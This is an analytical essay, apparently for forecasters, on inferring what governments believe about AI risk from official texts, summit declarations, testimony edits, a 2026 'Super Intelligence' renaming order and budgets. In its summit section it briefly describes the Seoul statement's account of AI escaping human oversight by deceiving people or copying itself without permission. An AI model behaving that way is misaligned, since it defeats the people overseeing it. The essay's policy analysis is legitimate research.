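| Channel between the governments | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

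The American name provides almost no evidence of what anyone in the administration expects AI to become, although it might suggest that Washington now expects machines far more capable than people. Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to the Korea Times. He wanted the new term to replace "AI" in all government documents, whatever kind of system they discuss. On 29 September he signed an order to that effect for official correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to the Indian news agency IANS.

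The order could also make word counts, a popular way of reading these texts, unreliable. Klippenstein found it significant that the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment never mentions superintelligence. If the agencies follow the order, the 2027 edition may use the term on every page about AI, and someone counting words would mistake the new vocabulary for a dramatic change of mind.

The governments also disagreed in public about whether Xi had accepted the term. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports that Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. Asked about the American wording, a Chinese spokesperson said China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The word "their" suggests that Xi had not agreed to it. The reply lets Trump keep making his claim to Americans without committing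 Beijing to anything.

The two governments' accounts had also differed earlier, after the May summit. The White House named rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers buy from China, as a concern, while China's main readout left them out, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Each government emphasises the parts that suit it. The points on which two accounts agree are usually the most reliable, since either government could embarrass the other by denying them. Here, both governments reported being willing to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

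The leaders described the purpose very differently to the public. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control". Xi had reasons to say this whether or not he worried about losing control of AI. China is behind in AI, by the American agencies' account, so it would gain if fear of AI slowed the leading country down, and few listeners would object to human control. If a worried Chinese leader would say it 95% of the time and an unworried one 80%, his statement raises a 30% estimate that Xi is worried to about 34%.

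Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, is a better source for the American side. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports him saying that the talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The first is loss of control and the second is misuse. His president had just said he wanted to leave AI alone, so Bessent gained less than Xi by mentioning the danger. But he did have to justify talking to a rival about a technology in which Americans are told they must win, and a danger both countries share is the easiest justification. The article also reports that China's spokesman used the dialogue to argue that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

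By November, Bessent was describing the dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed this next to Xinhua's account, in which Xi urged that AI remain under human control. The two statements concern different dangers. A general could insist on approving every strike without ever considering whether a system might resist being shut down. Xinhua also attributed its sentence only to Xi, so it is not evidence that Trump agreed.

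Governments gave up little by making any of these statements. The incident channel may eventually provide stronger evidence, because a government that used it honestly would be admitting to its main rival that it had lost control of a system or let one be stolen. Until then, actions against the other side are more informative. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American companies that rent out computing power stand to lose customers, and Beijing objected publicly. The rule is good evidence that the administration takes China's progress in AI seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone fears AI itself.

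### What the director told the Senate

A government's home audience includes voters, legislators and, for officials the President can dismiss, the President. Tulsi Gabbard's office stated twice in its prepared Senate testimony of 18 March that the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment follows the President's priorities (ODNI, 2026). Agreement between the assessment and his National Security Strategy therefore isn't independent evidence. If both describe AI mainly as a contest with China, a forecaster should count that as one piece of evidence. A point that appears in the assessment but not in the strategy would be more informative.

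*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard 2026), the transcript of what she said, differs from her prepared text in several places.

| Passage on AI | Prepared | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First point | AI is rapidly changing the threat landscape | China is the most capable competitor |
| China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Included | Missing |
| "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." | Included | Missing |
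| Need for humans to control machines that may act against Americans' interests | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Adopting AI widely | "poses risks" | "poses serious risks" |

These changes could reflect political motives. Moving China to the front fits an administration that sees AI as a race, and dropping China's 2030 ambition two months before Trump's visit to Beijing fits one that wants a successful summit. The 2030 ambition may also have disappeared because someone noticed the garbled clause about China overtaking the United States and cut it along with the sentence before it. The written assessment still contains the 2030 aim, so the official position didn't change.

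The added "serious" is weak evidence too, because speakers often use a stronger word when reading aloud. In the delivered version, Gabbard also attached "The IC assesses" (IC means intelligence community) to her statements about AI. She added the phrase throughout the speech, including to passages on Russia, Iran and Latin America, so it doesn't suggest firmer analytic backing for the AI statements in particular.

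Whoever made these edits changed the sentences on either side of the one on human control but left that one as it was. This makes it more likely that the sentence was deliberate, and partly answers the worry that the testimony was drafted too carelessly to be strong evidence. It doesn't show that analysts had studied the danger. Agencies normally assess threats and leave recommendations to policymakers, and this sentence is worded as a recommendation.

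By the time Gabbard addressed the senators, she had changed her account of Iran's nuclear programme, which shows what pressure from above might look like. The United States was at war with Iran again, and the prepared sentence would have weakened the case for the war. She may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassment, but the version she delivered was less awkward for the White House.

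### The missing disinformation

AI-generated falsehoods were prominent in the same setting in 2024. According to Defense One, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that year that generative AI would make election interference cheaper. The CIA director said extremists in the Arabian Peninsula were using AI videos to inspire attacks, and the Director of National Intelligence said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns over Ukraine. The 2025 assessment mentioned Russian deepfakes but did not discuss their purpose or effect. In 2026, Defense One found no meaningful mention of the subject in the report or at the hearing.

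The tools had not become worse at producing false videos in the meantime, but the government had closed a State Department office working on the problem and pressed social media companies to moderate less. The same week as the hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". The EU regulates the platforms, so it has its own reasons to say this, but her remark makes it harder to argue that the danger had faded.

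This omission is strong evidence of the official position but very weak evidence of what analysts think. Suppose analysts who still thought AI disinformation was a serious threat would include it in the 2026 report only 10% of the time, because they knew the White House disliked the subject, and analysts who had changed their minds would include it 3% of the time. Someone who was 80% sure in 2024 that the analysts were worried should still be about 79% sure after seeing the omission.

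Readers can also supply an adversary that a document does not name. For example, Defense One described the data-extortion campaign that Gabbard mentioned as "China-run", although both versions of her testimony attributed it only to "cyber actors".

### Threat inflation

If officials gain by frightening people, a reader might discount every warning. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The CIA's white paper on Iraq, which left out doubts about its claims, is a standard example.

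The definition is hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about what a disinterested analysis would conclude. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% will find most official warnings timid, and someone who puts it near zero will find the same warnings inflated. Critics of the idea also point out that it benefits from hindsight, because people remember the threats that officials exaggerated and the wars that followed, and may not count the dangers that officials played down.

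A forecaster can avoid the first problem because she wants to know what officials believe, not how dangerous AI is. For her, a warning is inflated if it is more alarming than what the officials behind it privately believe. An inflated warning can still turn out to be correct, for example if an official exaggerates a threat he privately considers modest and the threat proves to be as serious as he claimed.

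The motives for exaggerating also depend on the danger. A military service that wants money has a strong motive to make China's AI sound formidable. Cyber agencies want companies to install updates, so they have reason to make AI-assisted hacking sound imminent. It is harder to name an office that would gain from exaggerating the risk of losing control of AI. A testing institute might get a larger budget, but the departments buying AI, and the White House that wants them to buy it faster, would have to explain why they were continuing. Readers should therefore discount statements about loss of control less than statements about a rival.

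### Securitization

Some scholars of international relations argue that calling something a security threat is itself a political act. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this theory, called securitization, in the 1990s. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises the steps. A political actor presents something as an existential threat to an object that people value, such as the nation, and asks an audience to accept urgent measures outside the normal rules. If the audience agrees, the actor has securitized the issue. The process works the same way whether or not the threat is real.

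Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of threat and risk in 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They sorted passages under 30 codes and found about three times as many on risk as on threat. Some government officials wrote about threats, identifying an adversary and calling for exceptional action, while others wrote about risks, meaning diffuse future harms that regulators can manage. Officials' language seemed to depend on their department. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Technical organisations were more likely to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity.

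This is useful to a forecaster mainly as a warning that, if departments have habitual styles, an alarming paragraph from a defence ministry and a calm one from a commerce ministry may reflect the same belief. The study can't show what the officials believed, since the researchers counted how often ideas appeared in texts they had selected. They conclude that governments should mostly handle AI through ordinary risk management, because that makes lasting cooperation easier. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might reply that emergency language is meant for exceptional cases like this one.

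Other critics have attacked the theory itself. Thierry Balzacq (2005), in *The Three Faces of Securitization*, argued that it doesn't explain the audience's role well enough, although success depends on the audience's consent. It is unclear, for instance, whether the audience for the Five Eyes statement is the executives who read it or the legislators who might pass new laws. Lene Hansen (2000) objected that a theory about speech misses people who can't safely speak about what threatens them, such as women in Pakistan who risked punishment if they reported violence. Analysts who can't write about disinformation face a much milder version of the same problem, and a study of official words would miss that danger too.

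Officials can also treat something as an emergency without saying much. The Five Eyes agencies' joint statement used urgent language but asked only for ordinary measures, such as faster updates and better passwords. The American government's restrictions on Anthropic's models that month were far more unusual and stopped people from using a commercial product almost overnight. CyberScoop reported that a threat intelligence report by Amazon persuaded the administration to act, and that older models, including free Chinese ones, could already do what Amazon had described. Compared with the joint statement, the restrictions are better evidence that someone senior was alarmed about misuse, though a government can be alarmed for poor reasons.

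## Inherited, negotiated and legally required wording

A sentence about AI can appear in a public document without anyone having considered, for that edition, whether it is true. A drafter may have copied it from the previous edition, it may be the most that every signatory would accept, or a law may require a passage on the subject. Boilerplate is wording that officials carry over from earlier texts or insert by routine, without fresh judgement. Negotiated wording does involve judgement, but much of that judgement is about what the other parties will sign. In all these cases the sentence might well have appeared whatever the officials believed, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than its tone suggests.

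### What successive American strategies share

In a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, Skinner, Chin and Yoo analyzed the 23 American national security strategies from 1977 to 2022, which total 899 pages and nearly 16,000 sentences. They counted keywords and country names, and calculated the share of sentences about each region. They also used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that often occur together and estimates how much of a text each group takes up.

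Skinner and her coauthors found a lot of continuity between presidents who disliked each other's policies. Barack Obama's 2015 strategy used the word "competition" only a handful of times. Donald Trump's 2017 strategy used it and related words 42 times, and Joe Biden's 2022 strategy used them 90 times. Asia was the most prominent region under all three presidents. Technology and investment was the second most prominent topic under Obama and Trump, and the most prominent under Biden. Skinner had worked on China strategy in Trump's State Department, so the finding that Biden kept the emphasis on rivalry suits her, but anyone can repeat the counts.

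The counts can't distinguish copying from agreement, because the researchers measured topics and not shared sentences. The totals would look much the same whether Biden's staff pasted in Trump's pages on China or studied China afresh and reached the same view. Copying is less likely here because a new administration has a motive to sound different from the last one. Biden's staff kept Trump's theme of rivalry with China when dropping it would have set them apart, so the repetition is decent evidence that they believed in it. The orders on keeping AI systems controllable in Trump's June 2026 memorandum are similar evidence, because he attacked his predecessors in the same text and could have dropped the subject.

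Presidents inherit habits of layout and phrasing. George W. Bush's staff opened each main part of the 2002 strategy with a quotation from him, and the staffs of Obama, Trump and Biden later did the same. The phrase "state sponsors of terror" first appeared in the strategies in 1987 and remained common until 2006, after which only the 2017 edition used it. Its appearance in any one year between 1987 and 2006 is therefore weak evidence of what that administration believed.

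Comparisons over several decades can also mislead because the kind of document has changed. The strategies before 1987 were secret and named only a handful of countries each, while the published ones since then have named 52 on average. Skinner and colleagues link this growing breadth to a more complex world. But leaving an ally out of a public text can offend it, so some of the increase probably comes from the switch to publication.

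Events can still change wording that would otherwise be repeated. Biden's interim guidance of March 2021 never mentioned Ukraine, but his full strategy of October 2022 mentioned it 31 times, because Russia's invasion had forced his staff to rewrite their drafts. If an agency repeats its paragraph on AI word for word after a year of major change in the technology, most likely nobody reviewed it.

### Comparing two editions line by line

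A forecaster comparing editions should use the same kind of text from each year, such as the written Annual Threat Assessment, and not one year's report and the next year's testimony. She should then match the passages, since editors often move a paragraph to a different heading, and mark each sentence as unchanged, edited, new or missing. For every difference, she should look for a routine explanation. The whole report may be shorter, a new president may have rearranged the topics, or an editor may have replaced a word throughout.

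Software can find the differences but can't determine how much they matter. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) explains four measures economists have used to compare company filings. Two compare how often each term occurs in the two texts. The third counts the fewest operations needed to turn one text into the other, so adding "worldwide" to "We expect demand to increase" counts as one. The fourth adds up the words inserted or deleted and divides by the total. Adding "not" to "operators can shut the system down" would barely change any of these measures, though it reverses the meaning.

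Suppose an agency's report last year included a mild sentence on keeping humans in control of AI. The forecaster has already taken that sentence into account and puts the chance that the agency's leaders think loss of control is a serious risk at 30%. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for what she might find in this year's report.

| This year's edition | Chance with the belief | Chance without it | 30% becomes |
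|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger wording | 20% | 4% | 68% |
| Same wording | 75% | 81% | 28% |
| Sentence gone | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |

A sentence repeated from an earlier document barely changes an analyst's estimate of how worried leaders are about AI risk, because drafters tend to keep existing wording. It lowers the estimate slightly, since some worried leaders would have strengthened it. An edit is better evidence of what people currently think, because it takes effort and somebody usually has to defend it to colleagues.

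These figures assume that the same people are still in charge. After a hostile change of government, the new drafters have a reason to delete their predecessors' wording. If they would keep a warning 40% of the time when they shared the worry and 10% of the time when they didn't, then finding it still there would raise the probability that they share the worry from 30% to 63%.

### What altered company reports predicted

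Companies on American stock exchanges have to file an annual report (the 10-K) with a section on the risks they face. Much of the text stays the same from year to year. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, tested whether the changes mean anything. They compared successive annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that changed their text least and betting against those that changed it most.

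The investor would have beaten the market by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month over the following year, after standard adjustments for risk. When only changes in the section on risks were counted, the figure rose to 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year. Prices barely reacted when the companies filed, but moved over the next year and a half as the bad news foreshadowed by the edits came out.

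Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter, a maker of medical equipment. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that "additional charges" related to one of its infusion pumps were possible. In its next report, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't move. In early May, The New York Times reported that regulators had imposed a recall of the pumps, and the shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the article. The economists picked this case because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often edits carry such warnings.

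The paper's best evidence that comparison itself helps comes from download records obtained from the market regulator. When more investors downloaded this year's and last year's reports together, the share price responded faster to the changes between them.

The analogy with threat assessments is useful but has limits. Shareholders sue companies for hiding bad news, which may be part of the reason that 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Intelligence agencies may fear blame, but no shareholder can sue them over an outdated paragraph, so a change of view inside an agency is less likely to reach the text. Baxter's executives also knew more about their own pumps than any analyst knows about the AI systems of 2030. Finally, the economists could average over thousands of companies, so accidental edits cancelled out. Someone studying the AI pages of the Annual Threat Assessment has only a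 few editions to compare, so one careless editor could account for the whole pattern.

The results also concern what happened to the companies, not what their executives believed. Similarly, an agency's edit might precede trouble but reveal little about what anyone believed, if a lawyer had insisted on the change.

### One source, many documents

Four official documents that mention the same worry may not support it four times as well as one would. That depends on how the worry came to be included in each document. Suppose each mention has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the forecaster again starts at 30%.

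If four agencies reached their judgements separately, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, and her estimate rises to about 87%. If one agency wrote the sentence and the other three copied it, the ratio is only 2, and her estimate rises to about 46%.

Most real cases fall between pure copying and independence, because a drafter who pastes in a sentence has at least not objected to it. If each copy after the original had a ratio of 1.1, the four documents together would have a ratio of about 2.7 and would bring her estimate to about 53%, which is much closer to the figure for pure copying than to the figure for independence.

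A shared mistake, the same unusual phrase or the same examples in the same order are good signs of copying. Differently worded paragraphs can also have a common source, because two departments might each write their own after the same briefing from the same AI company. The forecaster should then ask what the company told them and whether either department could check it.

### The Bletchley wording

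In November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

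The signatories also wrote that substantial risks could arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase is about loss of control and is hard to read as a reference to criminals or rival states. China and the United States both signed, so both were willing to acknowledge that danger publicly.

They were not willing to go much further. They gave no probability or date, and did not explain what would count as catastrophic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the text does not mention AI taking over or everyone dying, but still thought it slightly better than expected. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed on "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", although the word "humanity" is not in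 the declaration.

The signatories used their softest language in the promises. They resolved to identify and understand the risks of advanced AI "and as appropriate act", and they used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in all, mostly about cooperating and making policy. The sentence on catastrophic harm has no such phrase. This would make sense if governments bargained harder over what they might have to do than over how to describe the danger, since agreeing to a description commits them to little.

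A text that everyone has to accept is better evidence about the most reluctant signatory than about the keenest. Every government that signed the declaration was at least willing to accept the word "catastrophic". A government that thought the idea absurd would have had some reason to object, though it might have accepted the word in return for the passages on innovation, development and national circumstances. The declaration can't show how far the more worried governments would have gone if they had written alone.

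The UK government used the same words in its press release, and news organisations quoted them. A search for the phrase therefore returns many pages, but they all trace back to one negotiation and add no further evidence of what governments believe.

### The summits after Bletchley

The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts with different signatories. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The following day, 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

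The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They agreed to work out shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. They also described loss of control more plainly, as a model's ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

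The change in wording may not mean that governments had become more worried in six months, because the list of signatories had also changed, and a group without China may have been able to agree on more. China's absence is weak evidence of what it thought about the danger, since it had signed the Bletchley sentence on control and may have objected to something else, such as a process led by other governments. A forecaster trying to find out whether beliefs had changed would do better to compare what the same government wrote alone on both dates.

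The Paris summit of February 2025 shows the opposite effect. About 60 signatories, including China, agreed on a statement about inclusive and sustainable AI that had no sentence on catastrophic harm. France, now the host, wanted to talk about investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain both refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, while the British government complained that the text didn't deal adequately with national security. Britain's refusal suggests that its officials still wanted stronger language on at least some dangers, so the disappearance of "catastrophic" between the two final texts may not mean that the fear had faded.

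### What a law names and what its authors may conclude

Congress can also use a statute to put a subject in a document. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the yearly defence bill, required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess threats that could badly damage or end civilisation. Its definitions list severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden, severe changes to the climate. The list ends with a broad category, intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies.

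The definition covers accidents with new technology but does not name AI. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced the bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so the inclusion of such accidents was not a response to the publicity around ChatGPT. It is fair evidence that the bill's drafters took these accidents seriously, but very weak evidence about Congress as a whole, because the defence bill ran to thousands of pages and few members can have read the definition.

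The Act also required the report to estimate the combined risk over the next 30 years, list possible threats even if they were very unlikely, and forecast whether the danger would grow over the next ten years. The department gave the work to RAND, which published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024.

RAND's report covers the five named dangers and AI. Congress had left a place open for emerging technologies, and somebody chose AI to fill it. By 2024 almost any team would have made that choice, so the AI chapter is very weak evidence about the government's beliefs on AI risk (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

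The law left the researchers free to conclude that AI was negligible or that it was the most dangerous item on the list. They found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, with AI among the causes. These judgements are evidence of what a group of well-informed researchers thought. The department funded the work, but that doesn't show it agreed with them.

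No statute required the State Department's contract with Gladstone AI. A bureau chose to ask about AI risk, whereas Homeland Security was required to ask, so the contract is better evidence that officials were curious about the subject.

Comparing editions won't help much with this document, because Congress asked for a new assessment only every ten years. The Act also required the department to supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in such catastrophes. Anything officials chose to write about AI in that strategy would reveal more about the department's own view than the assessment does.

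### The order that renamed AI

Wording usually changes through many small decisions, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers websites, reports, policy papers and correspondence.

Trump's stated reason for the new name was that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. The White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* likewise claims that the name conveys the technology's "true capabilities". For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" exactly as federal law already defines artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The name therefore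 can't be read as an official belief that machines now surpass people. Hindustan Times also connects the change with the technology's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter rules.

If an agency published the same page before and after the order, making only the required substitutions, any difference in word counts would come from the order.

| What a reader counts | Before the order | After the order |
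|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" or "AI" | 20 | 0 |
| "Super intelligence" or "SI" | 0 | 20 |
| "Superintelligence", as one word | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences about keeping the systems under control | 2 | 2 |

A reader who tracked only the old term would conclude that the agency had lost interest in AI. Only the last row measures its concerns. A search for "SI" is also unreliable because scientists use the abbreviation for the international system of metric units. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American authority on measurement, has already announced that it is switching to the new term for AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

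Trump's order also repurposed an existing term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers had used it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Before the order, an official who wrote of superintelligence was almost certainly referring to such systems, so the word was strong evidence that the office had at least considered them. Since the order, the word in an American document shows only that its author followed instructions. An analyst who wants to warn about the hypothetical systems now has to describe them, and a keyword search won't find the description.

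The change applies only to new American texts. Trump did not require agencies to revise earlier regulations, presidential actions or contracts, and an executive order can't amend statutes. Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's June 2026 memorandum therefore still refer to AI, as do the texts of allied governments. Anyone counting mentions over time should treat the two names as one term and mark the date of the order on the chart. If mentions of superintelligence rise in American documents but not in British or Australian ones, the order is probably the reason.

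The meaning may change again under the same name. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. As Arnold & Porter point out, only Congress can change the statutory definition, and nothing in the order requires the White House to publish the proposal. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, "SI" might cover fewer systems in a 2028 report than in a 2027 report, and a lower count would not be evidence of a real decline.

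The renaming could spread to company reports too. Trump has announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), though the regulator gave no details at first. If it does, thousands of companies will edit the AI passages in their filings in the same year. Software that compares each report with the previous one would flag all those edits, making it harder to find the few companies that had rewritten their warnings because something was wrong.

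## Budgets, programmes and orders compared with stated priorities

Officials can easily copy, soften or reword a sentence about AI, so many readers put more trust in what a government pays for and what it orders people to do. A government's revealed priority is the importance it gives a matter as shown by its money, staff, rules and orders. Similarly, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 inferring what shoppers prefer from what they buy. His inference requires knowing the prices and the shopper's income, because someone who doesn't buy champagne may love it but be unable to afford it.

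Applied to AI, the argument usually goes like this:

1. A government spends heavily on any danger it thinks matters.
2. The American government spends little on preventing a loss of control over AI.
3. Therefore the American government doesn't think that loss of control matters.

Ezra Klein made a similar argument when he told Ben Buchanan that the Biden administration's mostly voluntary measures didn't match what it claimed to expect. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but there are good reasons to doubt each.

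### Why a more worried agency may spend less

Suppose that two agencies are each deciding whether to spend $100 million on preventing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster, in the agency's view | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| How far $100 million cuts the chance | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
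| Expected loss avoided | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Gain after paying the $100 million | Nothing | $900 million |

Agency A thinks the disaster is ten times as likely as Agency B does, but it would only break even on the project, so it has no particular reason to fund it. Agency B has a strong reason to fund the project, and probably to look for others like it. A reader who judged by their budgets would wrongly conclude that Agency B thinks the disaster is more likely.

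Spending can still show a minimum for the probability an agency assigns to a disaster. If an agency weighs costs against benefits and spends $100 million to avert a $1 trillion loss, it must think the money cuts the chance of that loss by at least 0.01 percentage points. It must therefore put the chance without the spending at 0.01% or higher. Similar reasoning can't give a maximum, because an agency that declines to spend may think the disaster is almost impossible, or almost certain and impossible to prevent.

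Spending is better evidence of how worried a government is when money removes a fixed share of a danger. If $100 million removed a hundredth of any risk, that reduction would be worth $1 billion to Agency A and $100 million to Agency B, and the more worried agency would spend more. Flood defence roughly fits this pattern, because engineers know how to build walls and can estimate how much damage a higher one would prevent. AI-assisted hacking fits fairly well too, since faster software updates and tighter access reduce the damage. Researchers disagree about whether a government office could do much to prevent a loss of control over AI, so a small budget for that is weaker evidence of indifference.

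### What Washington and London pay for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the budget figures are listed under the old name.

Sources give different figures for CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress gave it $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The text accompanying the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, makes this a maximum and sets aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP, a Washington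 think tank, also uses $15 million and judges it too little for the work the administration's AI plan requires. NIST's budget office uses $11 million as its starting figure.

The administration asked for $28 million for 2027, as part of a request that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026). An increase within a shrinking budget is better evidence of priority than one within a growing budget, because the administration had to choose it over other work at NIST. But the first purpose *NIST Budget Update* lists is to speed up AI innovation, the global adoption of American AI and American dominance of the market. It then lists testing related to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models, and tracking of AI progress. It doesn't name loss of control, though tests of advanced models may reveal something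 about that risk.

The UK AI Security Institute is CAISI's closest foreign equivalent. Transformer reported that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer used a CAISI budget of $15 million and Associated Press used $10 million, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends around fifty or sixty times as much on its institute.

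The British institute studies hacking and chemical and biological misuse, and has published research on systems that might evade human control. Some of its budget therefore goes to loss of control, so that budget is better evidence of government concern about the risk than anything in the American request. But the difference in funding doesn't show that British ministers are fifty times as worried as American officials. Few of the companies that build the most advanced models are British, so technical expertise is one of the few ways Britain can influence them, whereas American officials can summon the companies' chief executives to the White House.

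Defence spending is much larger. In June 2025, Pentagon officials presented a 2026 budget request that included $13.4 billion for autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. For 2027, the administration asked for $102.5 billion for new technologies and autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

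The 2027 figure for autonomy is almost eight times the 2026 figure, partly because it includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that wasn't part of the 2026 line. Without that money, the increase is about fourfold, and that still compares a one-time expansion of production with a more ordinary annual request. The 2027 money is also part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and in November the Senate committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence bill.

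| Item | Amount | Status | AI risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Enacted | Misuse, rival's AI |
| CAISI, 2027 | $28 million | Requested | Misuse, rival's AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million a year | Current budget, worked out from the ratios | Misuse, loss of control |
| Pentagon, autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested | Rival's AI |
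| Pentagon, new technologies and autonomy, 2027 | $102.5 billion | Requested | Rival's AI |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026 | $235 million | Enacted | Rival's AI |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2027 | $414.2 million | Senate committee's bill | Rival's AI |

The last two rows are for the agency that enforces American export controls. The figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* and the committee's summary of the previous year's bill. The proposed increase is about 76%, though the agency controls many technologies besides AI chips.

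No row covers military failures. The Pentagon pays for testing inside its weapons programmes, so a targeting system's budget includes the cost of making sure it can tell a bus from a missile launcher. Few budget lines would therefore mention AI accidents, even if commanders took such accidents very seriously.

The Pentagon's $46 billion is 4,600 times CAISI's $10 million, but that ratio doesn't show how much more the American government cares about using AI than about making it safe. The Pentagon would be buying buildings and hardware, while CAISI mostly pays people to examine models that companies have already built. The fairest comparisons are between one body's budgets in successive years, or between two bodies that do the same job. By those measures, the American government is willing to spend more on testing than it used to, but much less than Britain does.

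### Late, hidden and misleading money

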